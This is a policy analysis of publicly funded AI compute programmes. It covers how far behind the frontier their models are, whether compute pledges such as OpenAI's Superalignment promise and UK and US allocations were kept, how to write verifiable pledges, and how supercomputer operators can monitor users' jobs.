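BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built the language model BLOOM. French research agencies gave the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million, and the final training run took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages. But when Bloomberg's researchers later tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it got 39 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Google had reported 69 per cent for its PaLM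 model three months before BLOOM's release.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed OLMo to give anyone a model whose data, code and intermediate versions they could study, rather than to match the frontier. The first OLMo scored about 28 per cent on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4 had scored 86 per cent almost a year earlier. Ai2 trained one copy on LUMI's AMD chips and another on Nvidia chips in a commercial cloud to check that the results agreed.

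Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the language model Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GH200 chips. Its developers reported that its largest version averaged 67.5 on a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Meta had released that model 14 months earlier, along with a much larger one. Apertus was therefore more than a year behind the best open models, and further behind the best closed ones.

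BLOOM and Apertus were both large national efforts, so they give a rough idea of how the gap between public projects and the leading models has changed. Apertus used 16 times as much compute as BLOOM, but the leading model's compute grew about 200-fold between PaLM and Grok 4. BLOOM used a seventh of PaLM's compute in 2022. To reach the same share of Grok 4's compute in 2025, Apertus would have needed about eleven times the compute it used.

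The Indian startup Sarvam has had better results on standard tests. *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, lists Sarvam 105B among the models launched under the government's programme by February 2026. The assessment gives scores of 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on Math500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and calls the model competitive with GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI had released GPT-OSS-120B as an open model six months earlier, two days before its stronger flagship, GPT-5. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on both tests, so these scores cannot show how far Sarvam 105B was from the best models of February 2026, which developers mostly compared on harder problems.

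Sarvam also had unusually large support. In 2025 Indian newspapers reported that the government had granted it 4,096 H100s for six months. If Sarvam used all of them for the whole period at 40 per cent of peak performance, it could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the compute used to train Apertus.

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered one winner up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which will make the model openly available in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*).

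EuroHPC did not say how many chips the prize represents. Its largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 GH200s. If the whole network had the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, the prize's 2.5 per cent share would be 1,000, and running them for a year at 40 per cent of peak would provide about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is one-fortieth of Grok 4's training compute, but nearly four times what DeepSeek used for the main training run of DeepSeek-V3. The consortium could therefore produce a strong open model if its methods are good, but it would need much more than the prize to match the leading models of 2027.

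### Training over the internet

Volunteers can also pool machines in different places, but slow connections between them make training difficult. Chips ordinarily exchange results after every training step, and home or office internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average the changes each copy has made from the common starting point, apply that average to the shared model, and start again.

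Prime Intellect, an American startup, used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, which it released with a technical report in November 2024. The sites exchanged results only once every 100 training steps and compressed each number from 32 bits to 8, which together cut communication by a factor of 400. Thirty contributors provided machines on three continents, with up to 112 H100s working at once. Even with sites so far apart, the chips spent about 83 per cent of the time computing.

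The INTELLECT-1 training run showed that pooling computing power works technically, but the model was weak. It had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Meta had used over 600 times as much for its largest Llama 3.1 model that year. Before fine-tuning, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, against 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The contributors, many of them companies, supplied whole servers with eight H100s rather than hobbyists' gaming computers.

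A year later, Prime Intellect trained a much stronger model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 Nvidia H200s in a conventional cluster, starting from an open model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Pooling chips over the internet remains useful to people who have them in several places and can't bring them together, but it mostly adds complications for a company that can rent one cluster.

### Methods and people that reached leading developers

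None of these models was at the frontier, but frontier models can still use methods developed on shared machines. One example is YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a language model can handle. Models trained on short texts usually fail on much longer ones because their training data had no words so far apart. In 2023, Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and colleagues found that they could fix this by rescaling the signals that encode each word's position, then training the model for a few hundred more steps. They thanked Stability AI and the volunteer research group EleutherAI for the computing resources that made the work possible. DeepSeek later used YaRN in DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used it in GPT-OSS.

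YaRN shows that leading companies adopt methods tested on donated chips. It is less clear that they would have lacked such a method without the donation. Two months earlier, researchers at Meta had published a simpler way to let models handle longer text. YaRN's experiments also used existing Llama 2 models, so they needed little compute by the standards of a national programme.

BigScience came closer to being first with its work before BLOOM. In October 2021 one of its teams published T0, a model trained on many tasks written as plain instructions, which could then handle tasks it had not been trained on. This kind of training became standard in chatbots, but Google had published FLAN, which used the same idea, about six weeks earlier.

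BigScience probably contributed more through the people it trained. At least three BLOOM authors later joined the French company Mistral and helped write the 2023 paper on its first model. Few people in Europe had trained a language model of BLOOM's size at the time. BigScience's researchers might otherwise have learned the same skills at a large company, but in smaller numbers and perhaps outside Europe.

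### What users would have done otherwise

NSF writes that the NAIRR pilot's resources enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". This is plausible for a university without its own cluster, but NSF does not compare the pilot's users with similar researchers who did not have access.

The programmes could make that comparison themselves, since they all turn applicants away. PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that India chose 12 model builders from more than 500 proposals, and the EU's challenge had a single winner. Agencies could follow the applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost, and see how many of the rejected applicants bought compute elsewhere, shrank their projects or gave up.

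OLMo would almost certainly have existed without LUMI, because Ai2 trained a second copy on commercial chips. BLOOM and Apertus more likely depended on public machines, because neither had an obvious commercial purpose and few investors would have paid for broad language coverage or open training data.

The EU's new model is a disputed case. *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral) argues that European private markets have not assembled the computing power that frontier training requires, so the public prize fills a gap. But it also reports that Mistral raised $830 million in early 2026 against 13,800 Nvidia GPUs in a new data centre near Paris. That is more than ten times the size of the EU prize as estimated above. Private capital can evidently pay for clusters of this size in Europe. It may not pay for an open model in 24 languages, though, so the prize probably affects which models get built more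 than whether Europe can build large ones.

The same question applies more strongly to grants for British startups. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the criteria as strategic relevance to the UK, a pathway to growth, technical quality and a substantial need for compute. The criteria don't include whether the company could pay for the compute itself. At the $5.60 an hour used earlier, a million GPU-hours would cost $5.6 million, which a promising AI startup can often raise from investors. The grant mainly saves such a company's founders from selling shares, and perhaps from a few months of fundraising. A startup with an unusual idea and no investors would gain far more, but the growth criterion makes it less likely to be chosen.

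The turn towards startups makes an effect on the frontier more likely in one respect. Sovereign AI says that applicants are building "frontier AI models", and its priorities include next-generation models and compute efficiency. These subjects are much closer to the work of leading labs than the fusion and medical projects in the open-access call, so the computing time is more likely to go into something that a frontier developer would want.

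It is less certain that the developer would get the method. Academics usually publish, while a startup may keep a valuable method secret. Sovereign AI's summary of its terms mentions due diligence and compliance with the law, including copyright, but no duty to publish. A discovery could still spread when employees change jobs or a larger company buys the startup. For example, the Canadian company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, according to aicentral. Both routes are slower than publication and may bring the method to only one developer.

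### The programmes' own aims

Faster frontier progress is not the main stated purpose of most public programmes, so their small effect on it is not in itself a failure. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals focused on making AI safe and reliable, including ways to protect models from attacks and check that they behave as intended. Projects in health care, the environment and education came second. Bruch lists better interpretability, security and trust among NAIRR's current goals, alongside faster AI research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often requires full access to the model's weights, which open models such as OLMo provide.

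Outside scrutiny, one of the uses Brundage and colleagues had in mind, is a strong part of the case for these programmes. A team with 32 H100s for a month can test many open models thoroughly, but it still depends on companies for access to closed ones. CSET also expects NAIRR to support research that companies may neglect. Such work can be very valuable without advancing the frontier.

The programmes' supporters also want AI research to be less concentrated in a few companies. Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of a bill to give NAIRR a permanent basis in law, argues that the bill would keep a handful of big firms from setting the field's direction by themselves, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. That goal is ambitious given how much compute NAIRR would have. According to a summary by the EA Forum Team, an analysis on the Effective Altruism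 Forum estimated that even a full-size NAIRR, costing $2.6 billion over six years, would have between a tenth and a hundredth of industry's compute, and this estimate was probably generous to NAIRR.

Davies and Vipra (2025) warn in *Computing Commons* that public compute can also strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, particularly where governments buy chips or cloud credits without trying to change who sells them. Europe has begun to spread its orders among more suppliers. Its new €388 million LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland will use AMD chips and come from Bull, a company owned by the French state (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). Buying from AMD gives governments an alternative to Nvidia, but both companies are American, and researchers may have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips.

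## Whether promises to supply compute have been kept

Governments and companies usually announce compute long before anyone can use it. They still have to install the machines and allocate time on them, and researchers then have to use that time. A promise can fail at any of these stages. The evidence on whether these promises were kept comes from news reports, audits, answers to parliaments and a study that scored companies' public documents.

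### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), described the promised compute in two ways. In the opening paragraph, the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment in general, and expected many teams to contribute.

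OpenAI's pledge was interpreted in different ways. The South China Morning Post described the compute as "secured over the next four years", which could include future purchases. The Decoder referred to "today's secured computing power", while the Center for AI Safety mentioned only 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. About six people familiar with its work told him that the team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Most of the sources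 said the problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said they had existed from the start.

Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to him and that safety work had to keep up with each new model, but by Kahn's account they gave no figure for the team's compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment and did not immediately respond to one from Quartz. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

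That is far below 20 per cent, but the two percentages may be shares of different totals. If OpenAI's compute grew four- to fivefold a year, as the compute used for frontier training runs has, the company would have had on average about twice its July 2023 compute over the team's ten months. Twenty per cent of the July 2023 amount would be about 10 per cent of that average, still several times what the team reportedly got.

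However, one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Five per cent of the July 2023 amount would be about 2.5 per cent of the larger total, not far above the reported share. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, providing 1 or 2 per cent in the first year would not have broken the promise.

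The consistent accounts and Leike's public complaint make it likely that the team got much less than it had reason to expect. Outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because they had no agreed definition of the 20 per cent and no records of who had used which chips. OpenAI could also have counted other teams' alignment work towards the 20 per cent. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their OpenAI shares, because the company's exit agreements let it take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that clause and that the company was changing its paperwork.

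### What companies disclose about their promises

The most systematic check of AI companies' promises covers eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They include testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. The companies did not promise any amount of compute, but as with compute pledges, vague wording makes the commitments hard for outsiders to check.

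In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the exact wording. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent. The whole group discussed the rest.

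OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent. The 16 scores average 52.5 per cent, which Wang and colleagues give as 52 in the published abstract and 53 in another version of the paper. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

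These scores measure what companies disclose, so their actual conduct could be better or worse. A company that guards its model weights carefully but keeps its methods secret gets no points for doing so. A company can also get a point while doing something that works against the promise. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies make no such models and got their points automatically.

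The indicator closest to OpenAI's compute promise is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. OpenAI came first overall without this point, and no other indicator covered whether a safety team had enough resources.

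Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after making a promise and distinguish new actions from what it would have done anyway.

### A British supercomputer under audit

Public auditors can see internal documents that outside researchers cannot. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported on the government's supercomputers and other research facilities in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (March 2026). The report concluded that the science department, DSIT, and its funding agency had been too slow to replace ageing machines.

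The UK's national supercomputer, ARCHER2, performs 19.5 × 10^15 operations a second. Even when it opened in 2021, officials believed some scientific questions needed a machine about 50 times as powerful. They commissioned a business case for one but did not approve it. In 2023 an independent review recommended building an exascale machine by 2026. The government developed a plan, then cancelled it in 2024 because of short-term affordability problems.

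The ARCHER2 supercomputer is due to close in November 2026. A replacement is now expected to start running about 13 months later, in December 2027, and to open to researchers in early 2028. It will reach exascale only in the best case. The funding agency hopes to limit the disruption by paying for a few smaller systems and giving priority on them to people who would have used ARCHER2.

The audit also gives a rough idea of the effect of delay. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late and ranked 22nd in the world, but would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time. By the time of the audit, it had fallen to 88th. A late machine can therefore match its specification exactly and still be less useful to researchers than the one they were promised.

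DSIT has set aside £750 million to build the new machine and run it for five years. It could spend all of this and still fall short of exascale, so a promise of money is a weak substitute for a promise of capacity. In an extreme example from elsewhere in the research budget, the National Audit Office found that the funding agency had spent £46 million of the £49 million set aside to upgrade a research aircraft before deciding to retire the plane.

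Audits of this kind depend on records of what was delivered. The European Court of Auditors found that monitoring of the EU's AI investment was not systematic. Without those records, an auditor can criticise the monitoring but will struggle to determine whether the promised results were achieved.

### From announcement to hours used

In January 2026 the British government also promised more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 (DSIT, 2026). The size of that increase depends on the starting point, and ministers' answers to questions in Parliament, collected in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give chip counts for three possible dates. Early users had only about 400 chips in July 2024. The two machines had about 6,470 in July 2025 and the same number in April 2026. Twenty times the 2024 figure is about 8,000 chips, and the programme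 had installed about four-fifths of that number by its launch. Twenty times the later figure is about 129,000, roughly sixteen times as many. The later figure is the more natural starting point because the programme had not opened in 2024.

Delivery dates can be just as ambiguous. The government has promised to expand Dawn, the Cambridge machine, sixfold. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister said in February 2026 that this would happen "by spring 2026". But a government announcement carried by Wired-Gov said only that deployment was "aiming to begin" that spring. In late April, Dawn still had its original chips, about 1,024 of them. The minister's wording gave the government about another month to finish the expansion, while the announcement's wording required it only to start by then.

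In the United States, the NAIRR pilot allocated far less compute to projects than its machines could supply. CSET estimated the total allocation at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the pilot's initial capacity of 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the full set of machines could deliver that in about 850,000 seconds, or ten days. If those machines equal 5,000 H100s, as CSET estimated, all the projects together received about 1.2 million H100-hours. One likely reason for the small allocation is that the machines also had other users. For example, the pilot could allocate only part of Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, and CSET could not tell how much.

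In 2025 Voltage Park promised a million H100-hours, nearly as much as that entire allocation. About 114 H100s running continuously for a year would supply that many hours. NSF named the type of chip and the number of hours, which makes the promise fairly easy to check, but it set no deadline. In 2026 the NAIRR Pilot still listed Voltage Park among its cloud providers, but it listed NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". These three companies may have already supplied everything they promised, or they may have stopped early.

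NVIDIA's promise would be harder to judge even with complete records, because the company expressed it in money. FedTech (2024) reported that NVIDIA was offering about $30 million worth of resources, starting with the equivalent of 1,000 servers for a month. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 5.8 million GPU-hours, which would be worth $33 million at $5.60 an hour, slightly more than the whole promise, but only a little over half of it at half that price.

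The table compares what happened at each stage. Dashes mark stages for which the announcements, audits, news reports and parliamentary answers give no amount.

| Promise | Installed | Allocated | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 | – | About 1–2%, as reported | – |
| UK: exascale supercomputer | None; plan cancelled in 2024 | None | None |
| UK: Dawn expanded sixfold, by or from spring 2026 | No extra chips by late April 2026 | – | – |
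| US: NAIRR pilot's initial capacity, about 5,000 H100s | Existing machines, some only partly available | About 1.2 million H100-hours | – |
| Voltage Park: 1 million H100-hours | Still listed in 2026 | – | – |

The last column is nearly empty, though operators often have the information. ARCHER2's operators, for instance, monitor how researchers use the machine to prioritize the most demanding jobs. Allocated hours can go unused, for example when a project starts late or its software does not work on the machine.

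### How to write a promise that others can check

Imagine a company that promises "20% of our compute" to an outside research group. It has 10,000 H100s and 20,000 older A100s, and has ordered another 50,000 H100s for delivery within a year. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 0.315 of an H100, so the company's installed capacity is

10,000 + 20,000 × 0.315 = 16,300 H100-equivalents.

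A quarter of a year has about 2,190 hours. The promise could mean any of the following:

| Meaning of "20% of our compute" | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalent hours a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of capacity on the day of the promise | 3,260 | 7.1 million |
| 20% of the installed chips, all of them A100s | 1,890 | 4.1 million |
| 20% of capacity including the chips on order | 13,260 | 29.0 million |
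| 20% of one year's original capacity, spread over four years | 815 | 1.8 million |

The largest amount is 16 times the smallest. If the company hands over 6,000 A100s, it can truthfully say that it has given the group a fifth of its chips, but a critic who includes the order can also truthfully say that the group got only a seventh of what it was due. The date matters too, because 3,260 H100-equivalents are only about 5 per cent of the company's capacity once the order arrives.

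Now suppose that the company instead promises 7 million H100-equivalent hours every quarter to named users, with its logs open to an auditor. The software that schedules jobs on a cluster normally records who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. If the logs show that the named users had 2,000 H100s for 1,800 hours and 5,000 A100s for 2,000 hours, the auditor can calculate

2,000 × 1,800 + 5,000 × 2,000 × 0.315 = 6.75 million hours.

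The company has missed its target by 250,000 hours, or 3.6 per cent. Future orders and work by other teams do not affect this result. Because the company could alter its logs to hide a shortfall, the auditor can compare them with the users' own records.

The promise should also fix the conversion rate between chips, because an A100 can be worth more or less than 0.315 of an H100, depending on the job. It should cover what happens when users turn down hours they are offered. Otherwise a company could offer all 7 million hours in the last weeks of the quarter, when nobody is ready to use them, and claim to have kept its word. A limit on interruptions would help too, since an owner who keeps taking chips back disrupts large training runs.

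### Protecting commercial secrets

Companies may object that such records would reveal to competitors how much compute they have and what they are working on. This objection is partly valid, more so for pledges of a percentage of compute than for pledges of a fixed amount. If a company reports that 7 million hours were 20 per cent of its compute, anyone can work out that it had 35 million. Competitors learn less from a report that it supplied the 7 million hours it promised, which shows only that it had at least that much.

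A company that considers the exact amount of compute it supplied too revealing could publish a range instead, but the promised amount should be at one end of that range. If the company promised 7 million hours, it could report "at least 7 million". A report of "between 6 and 8 million" would not show whether it had kept the promise.

It could also publish the figures late, when they are less useful to competitors, but users may need them sooner. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months, so a report with a year's delay would have appeared after the team had closed. A report with a one-quarter delay would have revealed any shortfall while the team could still have used the missing compute.

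A confidential audit protects the most information. The auditor sees the detailed logs but publishes only whether the company met its target and, if it didn't, how far short it fell. The public then has to trust the auditor, so the company should not be free to replace one whose findings it dislikes. The named users should also see the result for their own hours, which they mostly know already.

Wang and colleagues faced the same objection about the security of model weights, since publishing too much could help thieves. They accept that full disclosure would be unwise, but at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so they think the others could say more without harming themselves. Figures on the hours of compute supplied to outsiders are less sensitive than details of how a company protects its most valuable models.

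## How those who run shared compute can check its use

The job logs that show whether an owner has supplied the promised hours also record something about what users did with them, so they can help to check pledges about use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists as unsolved the problem of verifying that researchers use public compute as intended without exposing their private work to the people who run the machine. Public programmes partly address this through their application procedures, terms of use and logs.

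### One project on Isambard-AI

Suppose a British research group wants to train a small model that forecasts rainfall and applies for the smallest grant on Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol. According to Startup Networks' *Access to Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, a copy of the funding notice, this route is open to researchers in universities, industry and other organisations. The group would have three months to use up to 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 64 GPUs for six and a half days.

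The group describes its project and may have to answer due diligence questions. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* require it to guarantee that its answers are accurate, to exchange data with the machine only from approved locations, and to use the machine only for the project it described.

Each member then logs in, usually through a university account, so the university confirms their identity. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives each person a separate user ID for every project, which ties each job to one person and one project. Banks call identity checks like these "know your customer", and some governance researchers want cloud companies to make them too. A university login is better evidence of identity than a payment card, but it doesn't show what the person is training.

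While the group works, the centre records how much computing time it uses, its activity on the system, and when and from which internet addresses it connects. The University of Bristol's *Data Privacy Policy* allows the centre to keep system logs for up to five years and to share accounting information with funders and the users' home institutions.

The quota limits the size of a model the group can train. At an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 GPU-hours provide at most 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double this to 7.2 × 10^22, still below the 10^23 at which the EU presumes that a model is general-purpose. The operator can therefore be confident, without seeing any code, that the group did not cross that threshold with this grant alone. However, the group could combine several grants or start from a large model that somebody else trained.

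If something looks wrong, the University of Bristol can ask for information about a group's software and data to check that the group is following the terms. The university can also halt jobs, limit data transfers and suspend access. The centre may report minor breaches to the lead researcher or the funder, and breaches of the law to the police.

Finally, the group must share its useful results with the public. Anyone can then compare the group's paper with the project it proposed, but Hao and colleagues found that authors often use more GPUs than their papers state. A group could publish an accurate paper on rainfall and still have used half its computing hours for something else.

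### How far "unregulated" describes these programmes

ACCESS, the American network of academic supercomputers that replaced XSEDE in 2022, has similar rules. The table compares the policies for Isambard-AI with ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025).

| | Isambard-AI | ACCESS |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Login through an approved institution; separate ID for each project | One verifiable ID per person; lead researchers vet their teams |
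| Permitted use | The project described in advance | Work that fits the goals of the approved request |
| Forbidden use | Commercial work; cryptocurrency mining, except approved research | Work for financial gain; illegal activity |
| Publication | Users must share useful results | Research time is for open work intended for publication |
| Records | Computing time, system activity, internet addresses | Registration details and logs, for purposes that include accounting, monitoring and security |
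| Penalties | Halted jobs, suspension, closed accounts | Suspension or loss of access |

Both programmes are regulated in the sense that someone reviews or records what users do, but the main terms of both set no limit on the size or capability of the models a project may train. A team with approval to "train a language model for science", for example, may make it as capable as its computing hours allow. Isambard-AI's users must comply with British AI law and, where relevant, the EU's AI Act, so the programme mostly leaves such limits to legislators.

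The promise is therefore only as precise as the project description. If an applicant proposes to "study machine learning methods", almost any training run will fit that description, and the operator could not show a breach even with complete logs.

Reviewers could insist on more precise descriptions, but they mainly look for other things. An early NAIRR Pilot call listed six criteria: fit with the call's theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the machines, the team's experience and its estimate of the resources required. None covered the harm the finished model might do. In a 2025 NAIRR Pilot webinar, the examples of common reasons for rejection concerned resource estimates.

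Teams' estimates of the compute they need are meant to prevent waste, but they would also help with verification. If a team says it needs eight GPUs at a time for short simulations and then runs 500 GPUs for two weeks, the operator can ask it to explain the difference.

The British ban on commercial use seems to conflict with Sovereign AI's offer of up to a million GPU-hours to startups. Those startups presumably get the hours on different terms, so the duty to share results may not apply to them.

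### What an operator can see without reading code

Operators can learn something about a job from how it uses the hardware. The number of chip-hours sets an upper limit on the job's total FLOP, and power draw shows how hard the chips are working. An H100 can draw up to about 700 watts, and one that stays near this limit is busy, but a simulation of airflow can keep it just as busy as a language model can. Changes in power draw over time are more informative. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power draw often rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

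The pattern of traffic between chips is another clue to what they are being used for. In AI training, chips working on copies of the same model usually combine their adjustments to it after each training step. In a weather simulation, most traffic runs between chips that handle neighbouring regions of the map.

Memory use can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the model's weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Running the model with 16-bit numbers takes 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes to train and 14 to run, plus working memory in both cases. But some fine-tuning methods change only a small part of the model and need far less than 16 bytes per parameter, so low memory use does not rule out training.

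Copos and Peisert, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), tested how well such signals identify a job by measuring the power draw of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran a set of scientific test programs. They could recognise particular programs with precision and recall of up to 95 per cent. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of a program's runs that the method identifies.

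Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used records from the MIT SuperCloud, including GPU power, temperature and memory use, to identify which type of neural network each job was training. The jobs all trained known types, and the best classifiers were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

These results are encouraging for routine monitoring, but both teams used a fixed set of known programs whose users were not trying to hide anything. The 95 per cent figure also applies only to telling one type of neural network from another, which is a different task from telling training from other work.

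Reuel and colleagues expect determined users to try to evade detection. These users could add meaningless calculations to disguise a job's pattern of computation, or split the job between several accounts or providers. Identity checks help to link accounts on one machine, but not accounts on machines run by different organisations. Even without evasion, a classifier trained on this year's chips and software may make errors on next year's.

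Even a perfect classifier would leave the purpose of many projects unclear. An operator might notice that a project approved for airflow simulations is training a transformer. But the protein model ProtT5-XXL has the same basic design as many language models, so if a project approved to train a protein model trains a chatbot instead, the hardware may behave in almost the same way. The operator would have to look at the training data to find out.

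### False alarms

Misuse is probably rare, which makes a high accuracy rate less useful than it sounds. Imagine a centre that runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which ten break the terms. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. It produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms and 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false ones.

Fewer than one alarm in fifty is correct. If the centre suspended everyone the classifier flagged, it would interrupt hundreds of legitimate projects to stop a handful of illegitimate ones. The centre would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent to make about half of the alarms correct.

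A centre can reduce the problem by testing only large jobs and comparing each with the team's own resource estimate. When a job raises an alarm, the centre can first ask the team for an explanation, and inspect files only if the answer is unconvincing. Fewer cases then reach each stage, and most users never have to show anyone their code.

### More compute, more checks

A programme can also decide in advance which projects to check most closely. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed tiered access, with more review for projects that receive more compute. Projects with small allocations would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the programme would spot-check them. The largest projects would also undergo an extended review, follow a federal framework for managing AI risks, and agree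 on policies for publishing and using the model. The programme could require outside audits, or first release the model to a few dozen researchers and pay them for finding flaws.

Heim and Anderljung based the tiers on compute because models generally become more capable with more of it, and more capable models can do more good and more harm. A model's intended use is a less reliable guide to the harm it could do. For example, scientists who had built an AI system to find new drugs used it to search for highly toxic molecules instead, and it proposed several that it predicted to be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons.

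The proposal suggests setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used in the final training runs of the best current models, but does not specify the fraction. If the reference were Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of one-thousandth would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A British startup that used its full million GPU-hours would be well above that, at about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while a European "Fast Lane" project would be well below it. If the threshold were one-hundredth, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even the startup would face only light checks.

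A threshold of this kind rises with the frontier. If frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a project just above the threshold this year could be four times as large next year and avoid the full review. Better algorithms would make the model more capable still. A rising threshold is reasonable if the main concern is a model that can do things no other model can. It makes less sense for dangers that depend on what a model can do in absolute terms, such as helping to design a poison. A threshold fixed in FLOP suits those dangers better, but it would gradually bring more ordinary research under review.

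Some misuse, such as removing the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, needs so little compute that no workable threshold would catch it. Heim and Anderljung partly allow for this by suggesting stricter rules for sensitive fields, such as health care and biometric identification, and different thresholds for different types of model. Programmes would also need to add up each team's allocations, or a team could split a large project into ten small ones to stay under the threshold.

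The two researchers made the same recommendation to the British government in *Future of Compute Review* (2022). Another group of AI governance experts, in a submission with the same title, wanted to extend tiered monitoring to AI development in general. That would require legal reporting duties, since a funder can impose conditions only on compute it pays for. British and European programmes already have separate routes for small and large requests, so they could add safety checks for large requests without creating a new system.

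### Access to models instead of raw compute

Many researchers want to study an advanced model but don't need to train one. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argue in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that a public programme should offer them structured access, meaning controlled use of a model that stays on its host's machines. Researchers would send questions or instructions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. They could spend their compute budget on this access even when a company hosted the model.

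The host can see researchers' prompts and the model's outputs, which chip-level monitoring cannot show. It can watch for someone generating political messages in bulk, or block a drug discovery model from proposing any molecule above a set toxicity level. If researchers can download the model, the host can no longer monitor or restrict its use in this way.

Structured access is also cheap. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 needed perhaps 10,000 short questions and answers, or about 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price at the time, $0.06 per thousand tokens, this came to $24. They rounded the cost up to $100 and calculated that the United States could give $500 to each of its roughly 19,000 doctoral students in AI for $9.5 million, about what it had cost to train Gopher, a large Google DeepMind model from 2021.

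Structured access mainly rules out research on training, because nobody can test a new optimiser, model design or way of filtering training data by querying a finished model. Most of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample were about running or adapting existing models, so structured access could serve a large majority of these researchers. It could also exclude much of the work most likely to produce new pretraining methods for frontier developers. A government that wants more outside scrutiny of AI without speeding up frontier progress might see this exclusion as an advantage.

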